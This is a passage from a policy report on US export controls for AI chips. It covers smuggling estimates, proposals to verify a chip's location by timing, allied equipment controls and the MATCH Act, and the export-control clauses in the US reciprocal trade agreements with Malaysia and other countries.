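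Megaspeed's listing shows how the suspension makes enforcement harder for BIS. With the rule in force, listing Swiftdata would have covered every company in which it held at least a 50% stake. While the rule is suspended, BIS has to name each affiliate, and a new one could trade freely until BIS noticed it. Apex would have needed its own entry either way, because it belongs to Alibaba, not Swiftdata.

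The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test already covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries, whether or not the parent is on the Entity List. A listed company's subsidiary can still buy many items that are less sensitive, such as ordinary electronics and spare parts.

### How many chips reach China illegally?

Nobody has a reliable count. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, traced chips to China through university purchases and through shipments by way of Southeast Asia, but mapping routes does not reveal how much moves along them. CNAS, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and US prosecutors have each published figures, for different things:

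| Source and period | Figure | Method | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median 140,000 | Combined reports of individual cases with judgements about how many went unreported | The unreported share |
| Financial Times, three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | Sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade | May miss sellers or count resold chips twice |
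| Bloomberg, 2023 to November 2025 | $4.6 billion imported by Megaspeed's affiliates | Trade records | Measures imports, with no proof of diversion |
| US prosecutors, six investigations | "Billions of dollars" | Evidence gathered for criminal charges | Covers only schemes they found, and most remain allegations |

At $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, $4.6 billion would buy roughly 15,000 servers, or 123,000 chips. Megaspeed probably bought fewer chips than that, because it may have chosen newer, more expensive models. If a large share of its purchases went to China, the company could account for much of the CNAS median estimate for a year's smuggling. If none did, the $4.6 billion figure often cited in discussions of smuggling would have to be left out.

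The CNAS range is wide, but it is the most useful for judging the problem as a whole. Even its lower end is twice the Texas case. Its median is about 16 per cent of the 879,000 chips that BIS licensed for China in the six months to May 2026. If smuggling continued at roughly the 2024 rate, legal sales could easily have exceeded it had Beijing let the licensed chips in.

### Checking a chip's location remotely

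Some lawmakers want chips to report where they are. In the simplest proposal, which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy set out in 2024, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the reply time puts an upper limit on its distance from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

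Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back,

maximum distance in kilometres ≈ reply time in milliseconds × 100

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres, which is consistent with a data centre in Johor, across the strait in Malaysia. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem closer unless somebody has copied its key.

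The method is less useful near China's border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from it, so a chip that replies to a server in Hanoi in 5 milliseconds could be in Vietnam or southern China. A chip that does not reply might be in China, but it might also be broken, switched off or on a network that its owner keeps separate for security. BIS would still have to investigate, but it could send its one regional officer to the sites where chips did not reply instead of choosing among thousands of buildings.

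The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export. Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and House members from both parties introduced a companion bill. As introduced, Cotton's bill would give Commerce 180 days to impose the requirement. Sellers would also have to tell BIS if they received credible information that a chip had been moved to another place or user, or tampered with. The bill has not become law.

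Nvidia objects to compulsory controls inside its chips, arguing that a built-in "kill switch" or back door would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. That is a serious objection to a feature that can disable a chip, but it applies much less to software that only answers a timing test. Nvidia developed optional location software in 2025, which makes it harder to argue that location checks are unworkable.

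Foreign buyers might still object to an American tracking requirement. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited calls in the United States for tracking features. Buyers in allied countries could also worry about what data the software collects, or whether a later law would add remote shutdown. A narrow, published design that outsiders can inspect would address some of these concerns, but not the fear that the US government might change the rules after the chips are installed.

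Location checks would not address much of what critics allege about Megaspeed. They could show that a chip was still in Malaysia, the main fact in dispute about physical diversion, but not whether a company in Shanghai was renting it. To find that out, BIS would need the data centre's customer records, and its November 2026 rule depends on operators to keep those records honestly.

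## Controls shared with Japan, the Netherlands and Canada

BIS needs foreign governments' help with export controls as well as inspections. Chinese chip factories buy machines from the Netherlands and Japan as well as the United States, so an American ban on chipmaking equipment does little if Dutch and Japanese companies can sell it instead. Both governments adopted their own controls in 2023. In December 2024, BIS issued a new worldwide rule and exempted machines shipped from either country from part of it. Congress is considering a bill that could end that exemption. Canada has shared controls with the United States since the Second World War, beginning with defence goods.

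### Why one country's ban is not enough

The hardest step in making a chip is *lithography*, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. ASML also makes older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, as do Nikon and Canon in Japan. A factory without EUV can produce fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with a DUV machine, but this is slower and spoils more chips. Other steps depend on companies such as Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States.

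The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a forum for coordinating controls on such goods. Its 42 member countries maintain a common list of weapons and dual-use items. Each member writes the list into its own law and decides which exports to license. The members change the list only by consensus, so any one of them can block an addition. China is not a member, but Russia is, so a proposal aimed at Chinese chipmaking would need Russia's agreement. The United States has therefore worked with smaller groups of supplier countries, asking each to adopt similar controls under its own law.

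### The Japanese and Dutch controls

The United States announced broad controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022, before any ally had agreed to match them. In January 2023 American, Japanese and Dutch officials reached an understanding in Washington that Japan and the Netherlands would restrict equipment exports too. The three governments never published it, so its terms are known mainly from the rules that followed.

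Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list in July 2023. Exporters need a licence to send them anywhere, with simpler procedures for 42 friendly countries and territories. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from sending EUV machines to China, and in September 2023 it began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines. Neither country's rule names China as its target.

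In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over some slightly older ASML machines that the Dutch did not yet control, if they were bound for advanced chip factories in China. The rule applied even if American parts made up a tiny share of a machine's value, but it exempted machines that the exporting country had put on its own control list. In September 2024 the Dutch government adopted the restriction that the Americans wanted by adding the machines to its list. This gave it control over the licensing decisions, and ASML began applying for licences to The Hague instead of Washington.

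### The December 2024 exemption

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American authority much further by creating two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covers specified advanced machines going to Macau or a Group D:5 country, including China. The other covers a wider range of equipment for companies that BIS has marked on its Entity List for their part in advanced chipmaking.

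Under both versions, BIS can have authority over a machine because it contains a chip from a factory that uses American equipment. BIS concluded that American tools are so common in chip factories that sellers should presume any chip was made with at least one. A Dutch or Japanese machine with even one chip in its control system would therefore normally meet the test, and almost every modern chipmaking machine has such a chip.

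BIS then exempted sellers in 33 countries from most of these requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists them, including Japan, the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom and 24 other members of the European Union. Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan are missing. For the first version of the rule, covering advanced machines sent to China, the results are as follows:

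| Machine shipped from | Seller | BIS licence under this rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Dutch company | No |
| Canada | Canadian company | No |
| Netherlands | Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes |
| South Korea | South Korean company | Yes, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Mexico | Mexican company | Yes, unless Mexico has equivalent controls |

A Dutch seller in the first row still needs any licence that Dutch law requires. The exemption covers only chipmaking equipment. The same BIS rule also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in AI chips, and did not exempt these countries from that restriction.

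Matching controls helped countries get the exemption, but BIS did not require them of all 33. BIS said it chose the countries because their governments belong to multilateral export control arrangements and have the legal authority to control the key equipment. Iceland and Bulgaria qualified alongside Japan, though neither has a comparable chip equipment industry. Japan and the Netherlands had used their authority to impose controls, and without those controls the exemption would have left a very large gap in the rule.

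BIS explicitly allows a seller in a country off the list, such as South Korea or Mexico, to avoid the first version's licence requirement if that country's government adopts equivalent controls and the seller has no parent company in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Membership in Wassenaar was not enough to put either South Korea or Mexico on the list, nor was Mexico's membership in CUSMA.

### The MATCH Act

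In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which would demand more from allies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill as introduced would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and write restrictions on five Chinese chip companies into law. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, explains in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) that if allies did not, BIS would have to extend American authority over all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology.

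An American law can expose ASML to American penalties for a sale that Dutch law allows, even though it cannot compel the Dutch parliament to legislate. The December 2024 presumption about chips shows how easily BIS could establish authority over the machine being sold.

The bill also covers maintenance. Japan and the Netherlands let their companies service machines already in Chinese factories, even types they could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Lithography machines need regular adjustment and replacement parts, so a ban on servicing could reduce China's existing production, whereas a ban on sales only limits its growth.

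Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor, argued in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that American equipment controls are stricter than those of close allies and put American companies at a disadvantage. He also said that Chinese buyers use front companies to get around restrictions on named firms, which is a good argument for applying the restrictions to the whole country.

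The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the MATCH Act on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to the vote tracker wtfvote.us (*MATCH Act*, 2026). In July lawmakers moved to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Chow reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The Nvidia scandal increased support for all three bills. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his backing, according to Political Wire (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

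Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which includes three chip measures and could reach a House vote that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Besides the Match Act, the measures are the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on chips, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would tighten control of chip sales, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report.

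ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten had called it "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary, given existing rules and agreements. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

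The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, or 15 to 21 per cent of the company's total 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. Morningstar also thought that ASML could sell most of the affected machines elsewhere because demand was strong. If so, ASML would lose much less revenue than that, but the Dutch government would still lose control over the country's exports.

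Jetten's objection has some merit because in 2023 and 2024 the Netherlands adopted the controls the United States wanted. If Congress overrides the resulting exemption two years later, South Korea and others will have less reason to think that matching American rules protects them. Supporters of the bill can answer that pressure worked before, since the Dutch government extended its controls to older machines only after BIS had claimed authority over them. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, doubts that the approach would work across many governments and calls it "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous".

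### What crosses the Canadian border without a licence

American export controls have long treated Canada almost as part of the domestic market. BIS's broadest national-security licence requirement covers every country except Canada, so an American company can send a Canadian customer many machines, chips and computers that would need a licence or a licence exception to go to Britain or Japan. American exporters generally do not have to file an electronic export declaration for goods that stay in Canada and need no licence.

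BIS still requires licences for some exports to Canada, such as certain items useful for chemical and biological weapons, and for sales to companies on the Entity List. The headquarters test for AI chips also applies in Canada.

Canada uses its Export Control List, a regulation under the Export and Import Permits Act, to keep exporters from avoiding American controls by shipping goods through its open border with the United States. Item 5400 requires a permit to send US-origin goods and technology not covered elsewhere on the list to any country except the United States. A standing permit, General Export Permit No. 12, allows most of these exports without an individual application, but not to destinations such as Cuba, Iran or North Korea.

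This cooperation extends even to Cuba. Canada restricts the movement of American goods from its territory to Cuba, although it does not take part in the American embargo and a Canadian order forbids companies in Canada to comply with some of the embargo's measures.

Item 5400 covers goods of US origin, unless processing outside the United States has substantially changed them. It may therefore not cover an H100 made in Taiwan, although other items on the Canadian list cover some powerful computers. A dealer in Toronto who wants to send an H100 to a Malaysian-owned company has to check both Canadian and US rules, and a Canadian permit would not replace the BIS licence.

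### Defence production sharing

Canada and the United States agreed in the Hyde Park Declaration of 1941 to coordinate their war production. Arrangements made in the 1950s let Canadian companies compete for American defence contracts on nearly equal terms, and American law now counts Canada as part of the US "national technology and industrial base".

The State Department, which controls weapons exports under separate rules, also lets many less sensitive military goods go to registered Canadian companies without a licence. It sharply narrowed this exemption in 1999, after American officials became concerned that controlled technology was reaching other countries through Canada. Canada then passed a law and set up a programme to screen and register companies handling such goods, and the State Department restored much of the exemption in 2001. Canada regained easier access by tightening its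 own controls, much as the Netherlands did with ASML's machines in 2024. Canada also learned that the United States could withdraw the exemption on its own.

### Canada's controls on quantum computers and chipmaking

In 2024 Canada acted outside the international arrangements to control technologies that their lists did not yet cover. Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2024), registered as SOR/2024-112, added five controls under a new item, 5506:

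- quantum computers with at least 34 working quantum bits and a low error rate, and their components
- circuits that work at or below 4.5 kelvin, about −269°C, which many quantum computers need
- technology for making *gate-all-around* transistors, a newer design that makes chips faster and less power-hungry
- dry-etching equipment used to make those transistors
- scanning electron microscopes that can image a chip in enough detail to copy its design

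None of these items is an AI chip, though the transistor and etching controls cover ways of making future AI chips. Exporters need a permit for every destination except the United States. *Amendments to Canada's Export Control List*, by law firm lawyers Horwitz, FitzGerald and Mesesan (2024), describes the controls as unilateral but aligned with those of the United States, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. Canadian officials had worked out the technical limits with allies and drawn on discussions within Wassenaar, so like-minded members could each adopt the same controls without waiting for consensus.

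In September 2024, BIS imposed controls on similar quantum and chipmaking items and created a licence exception for countries with equivalent rules.

The order cost Canadian industry very little. The government expected about six permit applications a year, and companies told it that they did not expect to export any of the chip-related items soon. The Dutch controls affected an existing business that sold many machines to China, so the Canadian order is weaker evidence of what an ally will give up to stay aligned.

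Canada has continued to add controls. In December 2024 the government proposed further quantum and semiconductor restrictions in the Canada Gazette. On 7 March 2025, three days after broad new American tariffs on Canadian goods took effect, it approved another order amending the Export Control List. *Canada’s Export Control List Guide Available and Updated*, by the customs broker GHY, lists chip manufacturing tools and cryogenic cooling systems among later additions to item 5506. CUSMA does not require any of these controls, but its security exception allows each member to adopt them.

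### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of governments that want to make AI supply chains more secure. Its members plan to cooperate on critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and to reduce their dependence on vulnerable suppliers, according to the Washington think tank ITIF (2026). The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration.

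The group had 25 signatories by August 2026. The Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Commission joined in June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). A separate AI Opportunity Statement had 35 signatories.

The Pax Silica declaration appears to be a political commitment with little binding force. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the EU's commitment as "working with global partners" on AI and supply chain security. The Philippines is also a signatory. When protests broke out there in November 2026, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. stressed that his country had signed no Pax Silica deal with the United States (Sarabia, *Marcos defends Pax Silica amid protests, clarifies no deal signed with US*, 2026), which he could hardly have said if the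 declaration were a treaty.

Signing has not protected members from American export controls either. Japan and the Netherlands are signatories, but the MATCH Act would still put pressure on them. Singapore signed at the launch, and less than a year later BIS began requiring licences to send it AI chips.

Canada attended the launch of Pax Silica as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. Neither Canada nor Mexico was among the 14 countries that had signed before Norway joined in May 2026, judging by the list in The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), and neither was among those announced in June. Staying outside has had no visible effect on Canada's access to chips, since Canadian-owned companies can still buy H100s without a destination licence. Mexican-owned companies can too, although Mexico has neither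 Canada's long history of shared controls nor its exemption for chipmaking machines.

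## Export control clauses in the US reciprocal trade agreements

Since 2025 the United States has asked many of its trading partners to cooperate on export controls as part of tariff deals. The most formal of these are called Agreements on Reciprocal Trade. Malaysia signed one in October 2025 and Indonesia in February 2026. In November 2026 BIS nevertheless began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to both countries.

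### How the deals are made and ended

In April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs, set country by country, on nearly all of America's trading partners. He then offered lower rates to governments that made concessions. In *Reciprocal in Name Only*, the trade lawyer Barry Appleton (2026) counted nine agreements signed by early June 2026, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan. Jordan signed one in July.

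Congress sets the objectives for a conventional trade agreement and then votes on the result. Its last general grant of negotiating authority expired in July 2021. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, told senators that the administration would not ask Congress to approve the new deals unless they changed American law. The deals rarely require such changes, because the main American concession is a tariff rate that the president sets by executive order and can raise the same way. Kathleen Claussen, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that the president has no independent power to make trade agreements that bind the United States.

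The partners had made their promises to get relief from the reciprocal tariffs, but on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind them did not authorise tariffs. The administration turned to other laws, and in June Greer's office proposed new tariffs on countries that fail to keep out goods made with forced labour. Countries with a commitment in a reciprocal agreement could qualify for a lower rate of 10 per cent. Appleton argues in *Settled Out of Congress* that this again gave the signatories something in return for their promises. But the lower rate rewards action on forced labour and has no evident connection to chips.

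Either side can end the Malaysian agreement for any reason by giving 180 days' written notice. The agreement has no dispute panel. A government that thinks the other has broken the agreement can act under its own law, after consulting the other "when practicable". Both can still impose tariffs for security reasons at any time.

### What Malaysia agreed to

Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), whose official text is reproduced by The American Presidency Project, requires Malaysia to work with the United States through existing multilateral arrangements and to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also ensure that its companies do not "backfill or undermine" those controls. It is to do this through its own regulatory process, so the agreement does not itself turn BIS's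 rules into Malaysian law.

To *backfill* is to supply goods that US export controls stop others from supplying. Suppose BIS refuses a licence for testing equipment bound for a Chinese chip factory, and a Malaysian company makes a similar machine without American parts or technology. The EAR would not normally cover the Malaysian machine, but Article 5.2 would require Malaysia to stop the sale. The clause adds less for an H100, because BIS already claims authority over that chip anywhere in the world. It still helps with enforcement, since Malaysian customs officers can open a crate in Penang, while BIS agents need permission to do so.

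The words "in force" could mean the controls that existed on the day of signing, in which case Malaysia has no duty to align with the November 2026 rule on renting out chips. They could also mean whatever controls exist at a given time, in which case Malaysia accepted rules that Washington had not yet written. The second reading seems more natural, because a commitment limited to the controls of October 2025 would soon be out of date. But an earlier article on border taxes refers to measures that the United States "may adopt in the future", and a Malaysian lawyer could ask why Article 5.2 lacks those words.

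The duty concerning blacklisted companies is weaker. Malaysia must cooperate "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with companies on BIS's Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions lists, within the limits of Malaysian law. This duty became relevant in practice in November 2026, when BIS added Malaysian affiliates of Megaspeed to the Entity List.

Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricts imports of goods or services from a third country and considers the restriction relevant to its economic or national security, it intends to notify Malaysia. Malaysia must then adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable with the United States. If the United States banned Chinese-made AI servers on security grounds, for example, it could ask Malaysia to restrict them as well. A Malaysian data centre operator might then struggle to buy Huawei's chips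 while still needing a BIS licence for Nvidia's.

Zafrul Aziz, Malaysia's trade minister when it signed the agreement, told lawmakers that "guardrails" in the text meant Article 5.1 did not oblige Malaysia to adopt US policies. He had some basis for this, since the measure must address a "shared" concern and Malaysia can reject a timetable it dislikes. But if the two governments disagree about whether a concern is shared, no independent body can decide, and the United States can respond with tariffs.

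Article 5.3 also allows the United States to end its agreement with Malaysia if Malaysia makes a new bilateral trade deal with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" and consultations fail to resolve the problem. This clause could apply to a deal with any country, whereas CUSMA's comparable clause covers only deals with non-market economies.

The penalty would be a return to the tariff announced in April 2025, which was 24 per cent for Malaysia, compared with 19 per cent under the agreement. Malaysia exported about RM200 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, some of them exempt from the tariff, so the difference would have come to less than RM10 billion a year. Since the Supreme Court's ruling, the United States would need a different legal basis to impose this penalty.

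Malaysia received very little on chips in return. The United States alone decides whether Malaysia is cooperating on security. If it decides that Malaysia is, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its export controls, but it has no obligation to do so. The agreement promises no quantity of chips, no exemption from licensing and no deadline for decisions.

### Indonesia, Taiwan and the unfinished deals

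Indonesia accepted similar terms. The Canadian law firm BLG's *The “deal”* describes commitments in Indonesia's agreement on export controls, sanctions lists and investment security, along with a penalty for trade deals that Washington dislikes. Indonesia must also adopt measures with an effect equivalent to that of American restrictions on third countries.

BLG found that "Indonesia shall" appears more than 200 times in the US-Indonesia agreement and "United States shall" only nine times. The count is a crude measure because it gives a minor customs obligation the same weight as a major security commitment. But Article 5.2 of the Malaysia agreement has the same imbalance, using "shall" for Malaysia in three paragraphs and "may" for the United States in the fourth.

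Taiwan went further in one respect by agreeing, according to Appleton, to align its controls with the American foreign direct product rule, through which BIS claims authority over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. If Taiwan enacts an equivalent rule, a local dealer who sends an H100 to a forbidden buyer could be prosecuted in Taiwan as well as face American penalties. The commitment probably changes little for TSMC, which already has to follow BIS's rules to keep using American machines and software.

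The University of Calgary School of Public Policy's *New North America Insights* summarises a count of the deals by Inu Manak of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made before Indonesia and Taiwan signed. Of 18 announced deals, five were final agreements, 12 were frameworks still under negotiation, including those with Japan and South Korea, and one, with India, was at an even earlier stage. All of the agreements and frameworks had text on economic security. Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment are much firmer than a framework, but they come from a Japanese regulation adopted in 2023.

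It is easier to tell which countries have signed agreements than which agreements are in force. The agreement with Malaysia takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, lists no implementation date for the American commitments.

In March 2026 Johari Abdul Ghani, Zafrul's successor as Malaysia's trade minister, reportedly called the agreement "null and void" because of the Supreme Court's ruling. According to BLG, some later reports said his ministry had called this a misstatement, while another said that his position "remains". Indonesia had not yet ratified its agreement when BLG wrote in spring 2026, and faced domestic pressure not to. It was therefore unclear whether either government was bound by the security clauses it had accepted.

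### The Calgary study

The broadest comparison is *The New ART of the Deal* (Dade and Giordano, 2026), a University of Calgary paper that examines American deals with 21 countries. It uses the term "Agreements on Reciprocal Trade" loosely, for everything from formal trade agreements to frameworks, memorandums and news releases. The president can negotiate, change and end all of them without Congress.

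Four of the 21 countries (South Korea, Jordan, El Salvador and Guatemala) already had comprehensive free trade agreements with the United States that Congress had approved, but they still had to negotiate again.

In *The ‘red line’ in U.S. trade talks that sets Canada apart*, Smith (2026) reports that the study analysed 19 deals and that most of the countries had agreed to cooperate with the United States on restricting trade with non-market economies. There may be fewer deals than countries because one deal can cover more than one country. Carlo Dade, who co-wrote the study, told Smith that many foreign leaders "ate crow".

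These results show how often the United States obtained such language, but they are weaker evidence of how many governments are legally bound by it. A sentence in a news release does not bind a country in the way Article 5.2 would bind Malaysia. Claussen told Forster (2026), in *Why other U.S. trade deals are a poor guide for Canada*, that the recent deals contain very few "shall" commitments and are "very aspirational". That description fits many frameworks and joint statements, but it is hard to reconcile with the Indonesian text.

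### Does alignment buy access to chips?

If signing earned better access, the countries with full agreements should need fewer licences than those without them. For a locally owned company that wanted to buy H100s at the end of November 2026, the position was as follows:

| Country | Trade deal with the United States | BIS destination licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Reciprocal agreement, signed October 2025 | Yes |
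| Indonesia | Reciprocal agreement, signed February 2026 | Yes |
| Thailand | Framework | Yes |
| Singapore | Older free trade agreement | Yes |
| Taiwan | Reciprocal agreement, signed 2026 | No |
| Japan and South Korea | Frameworks; South Korea also has an older free trade agreement | No |
| Canada | CUSMA | No |

Taiwan, Japan and South Korea need no licence, although only Taiwan signed an agreement and the other two had frameworks. All three were on the AI Diffusion Rule's list of favoured countries in January 2025, before any of these deals existed. Malaysia and Indonesia, which signed agreements, received the same terms as Thailand, which had only a framework. The UAE got much better access than Malaysia through a separate arrangement.

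Cambodia comes closest to being an exception. It signed its agreement in October 2025, a month before the State Department decision that led BIS to remove the country from Group D:5. As a result, Cambodian-owned companies no longer fail the headquarters test. The timing suggests that better relations helped, but the trade agreement was only one part of those relations.

The Malaysian agreement also includes a plan to buy American goods, which BLG's summary lists as $150 billion of semiconductors, aerospace components and data-centre equipment. American cloud companies can still bring advanced chips into Malaysia without a destination licence, but a Malaysian company that wants to buy H100s as part of that total now has to ask BIS for permission first.

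One explanation for the licence requirement is that BIS based it on where chips were likely to be diverted, regardless of which trade agreements governments had signed. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and Megaspeed's operations there were already under suspicion. This would also explain why Singapore was on the list despite its older free trade agreement.

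The two governments were slow to carry out their agreements, which may also have counted against them. BIS had little reason to reward a promise that Malaysia's trade minister had called void. But BIS included Malaysia even though the country had introduced its notice requirement for exports of American AI chips three months before it signed the agreement.

Another possible reason is that Greer's office handles trade agreements, while BIS issued the November rule, using a text that it said came from the Treasury and the National Security Council. Article 5.2 does not require the officials who write an export rule to consult Malaysia or give it credit for its trade commitments.

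The risk of diversion is enough to explain the choice of countries. A more cynical explanation is that the administration wanted new leverage after the Supreme Court struck down its emergency tariffs. Malaysia was still negotiating with Washington, and Johari said in November that the talks would continue into the first quarter of 2027, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026). He wanted to keep the total tariff on Malaysian goods at or below 19 per cent. The licence requirement gives Washington more leverage in those talks, but that is weak evidence that leverage was the motive.

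### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's first response was to comply. On 18 November Johari said that data-centre operators should follow the new rule, and he was seeking clarification about licences and services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported. The rule took effect the next day. A deputy minister then told parliament that Malaysia would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs.

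Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies could be exported only to the United States, but would not agree to similar restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had raised the matter with Trump, Greer and Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

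The condition Anwar described applies to chips made in Malaysia and sent abroad, whereas BIS's destination requirement applies to advanced chips going into Malaysia. Neither the November rule nor the main text of the 2025 agreement requires American companies to export their Malaysian-made chips only to the United States. Anwar presented the condition as part of negotiations still under way.

Anwar's position could still conflict with Article 5.2, depending on what counts as one of Malaysia's "companies", which the text does not define. A Chinese company might, for example, build a factory in Penang to make chips for Chinese customers who can't buy American ones. If the company's Malaysian subsidiary counts, its sales could be the backfilling that Malaysia promised to prevent. Anwar can welcome the factory without breaking the agreement if the clause covers only Malaysian-owned companies.

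By 6 December Anwar was calling the chip restrictions quite worrying but under control, and had asked two ministers to assess their effects.

### The case for the clauses and the objections

The American case for these clauses starts from the premise that export controls are weak when one country imposes them alone. A bilateral agreement can extend them to another country without the consensus that the Wassenaar Arrangement requires. USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* presents cooperation on export controls, investment and tariff evasion as a way to make supply chains more resilient.

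Supporters of the matching clause can make a similar argument about imports. The US goods deficit with China fell by nearly a third in 2025, but China's total trade surplus reached a record $1.19 trillion as its exports to Southeast Asia and other regions surged, according to WITA's *A Great Wall Around China*. A tariff on Chinese goods is much less effective if the goods can reach American customers through Malaysia. In a study republished by Dhaka Courier, Mary Lovely and Christine Wan of the Peterson Institute for International Economics describe the agreements as a legal architecture for drawing trading partners away from China.

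Malaysia's trade ministry defended signing the agreement, which it said fully protected the country's sovereignty and was a measured response to American tariffs, according to The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025). Zafrul told lawmakers the agreement was the best outcome available to a trading nation dealing with the world's largest economy.

Critics object most strongly to the loss of control over foreign policy. Malaysia, which trades heavily with both China and the United States, agreed to follow American restrictions it had no part in writing. If it considers a restriction unwise, it has no tribunal to appeal to. *The New Agreement on Reciprocal Trade between the U.S. and Jordan* (2026) calls Jordan's version "totally one sided" and warns that Canada and Mexico should expect similar demands in the CUSMA review. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy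 group, criticises the lack of meaningful consultation with Congress or the public.

Greer responds to critics who doubt Washington's reliability by saying that the United States has kept its commitments. In an August 2026 interview, he asked which signed deal it had failed to respect. The November licence requirement is consistent with his claim, because the United States never promised Malaysia access to chips in their agreement. That is a fair legal defence, but it also supports the critics' complaint that the United States promised so little.

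Some who want stronger joint controls would offer partners far more than these agreements do. ITIF (2026) proposes a partnership in which democracies adopt a common export control system and, in return, trade with one another almost without barriers. Malaysia accepted many of the obligations that such a scheme would impose but still faced a 19 per cent tariff on much of what it sold to the United States.

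A one-sided agreement may also be less useful to Washington in the long run. Appleton argues that governments which sign under pressure will back out when the pressure eases. He cites the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact. After the United States left it in 2017, the eleven remaining countries, including Malaysia, suspended 22 provisions, almost all of which had been American priorities. If Malaysia abandoned Article 5.2 in the same way, BIS would keep its legal authority over H100s in Johor but have a weaker claim to Malaysian officials' help in finding them.

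## What the text of CUSMA says about export controls, data and computing

CUSMA does not commit its members to align their export controls. Malaysia, by contrast, promised in its reciprocal agreement with the United States to follow American controls. CUSMA also does not guarantee any member a supply of chips.

CUSMA limits restrictions on exports between its members, and it remains in force although the United States declined to extend it in July 2026. If BIS began requiring licences for exports to Canada, the Canadian government could argue that the United States had breached that limit. The United States would almost certainly invoke the treaty's security exception, which is very broad.

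### What the treaty promises on chips

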